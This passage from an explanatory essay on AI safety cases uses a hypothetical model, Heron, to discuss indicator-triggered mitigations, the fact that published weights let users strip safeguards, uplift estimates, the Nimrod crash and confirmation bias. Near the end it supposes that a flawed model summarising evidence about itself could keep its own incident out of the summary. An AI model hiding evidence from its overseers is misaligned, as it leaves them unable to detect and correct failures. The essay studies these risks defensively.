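The middle step would stop the risk from growing while engineers look for a solution, much as a halt to deliveries would have done for the 737 MAX. Each action should take effect automatically unless the person responsible signs a written exception that justifies not acting and has an expiry date. An exception may be reasonable if, for example, hospitals depend on a feature that the developer would otherwise switch off.

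The first step should require few resources because the indicator is noisy. If ten testers' times vary widely, their average could easily fall from 40 hours to 30 by chance.

### Once the weights are public

None of those restrictions would work if the developer had published Heron's weights, because users could remove the safeguards from their own copies. The last row of the uplift table would then apply, with an uplift of $111 million a year. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore assume in its safety case that the safeguards will fail.

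The developer could still hold back more capable versions and ask websites to stop distributing the dangerous one, which would slow some people down. Companies that run Heron for their own customers could add filters and monitor use. The developer could also tell governments and likely targets what the model can do, ideally before telling the public.

Beyond that, only better defences outside the developer's control would help. Clymer and colleagues explain that such defences fit the same uplift model, because they reduce either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. Their example is using AI to find and repair software flaws quickly, as in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. Defenders would have to cut the damage from each successful attempt by 82% to reduce Heron's uplift from $111 million to $20 million. This could take years, so the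 developer would need to arrange it before publishing the weights.

### Cost, bias and automation

A safety case can be expensive and still be wrong. In September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died, according to a speech by the judge who led the official review (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case missed the key dangers, and those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

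More frequent updates would not have corrected that assumption. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common criticisms of safety cases but consider confirmation bias a credible one, because people asked to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly objects that safety cases harm developers' thinking, and says developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life, but they accept that a poor one can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision already made.

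Indicators partly protect against this bias, because the developer sets the limits before it sees the results. But the same people may choose indicators that are unlikely to cross their limits, so reviewers of the safety case should check that choice too. It is unclear how well any of this works. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found little evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators.

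The work needed to keep a safety case current depends on how much of it the developer has to redo. In the filter example, staff would re-examine three claims and leave the rest alone. Continuous testing takes more work, and Clymer and colleagues warn that tests with very cautious assumptions could burden companies with false alarms. They also suggest versions of their method that take less work.

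Developers will be tempted to save money by having AI gather and summarise the evidence, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that AI systems and the evidence about them may soon change too fast for people to maintain safety cases by hand. But an automated search can miss the most important item without anyone noticing, as Anthropic found when its AI agent missed the transcripts containing a fourth incident. The danger is greater if the developer uses Heron to summarise evidence about Heron, since a flaw in the model could both cause an incident and keep it out of the summary. Staff should therefore read a random sample of the material the software set aside, and a person should approve any change that makes the safety case more favourable.
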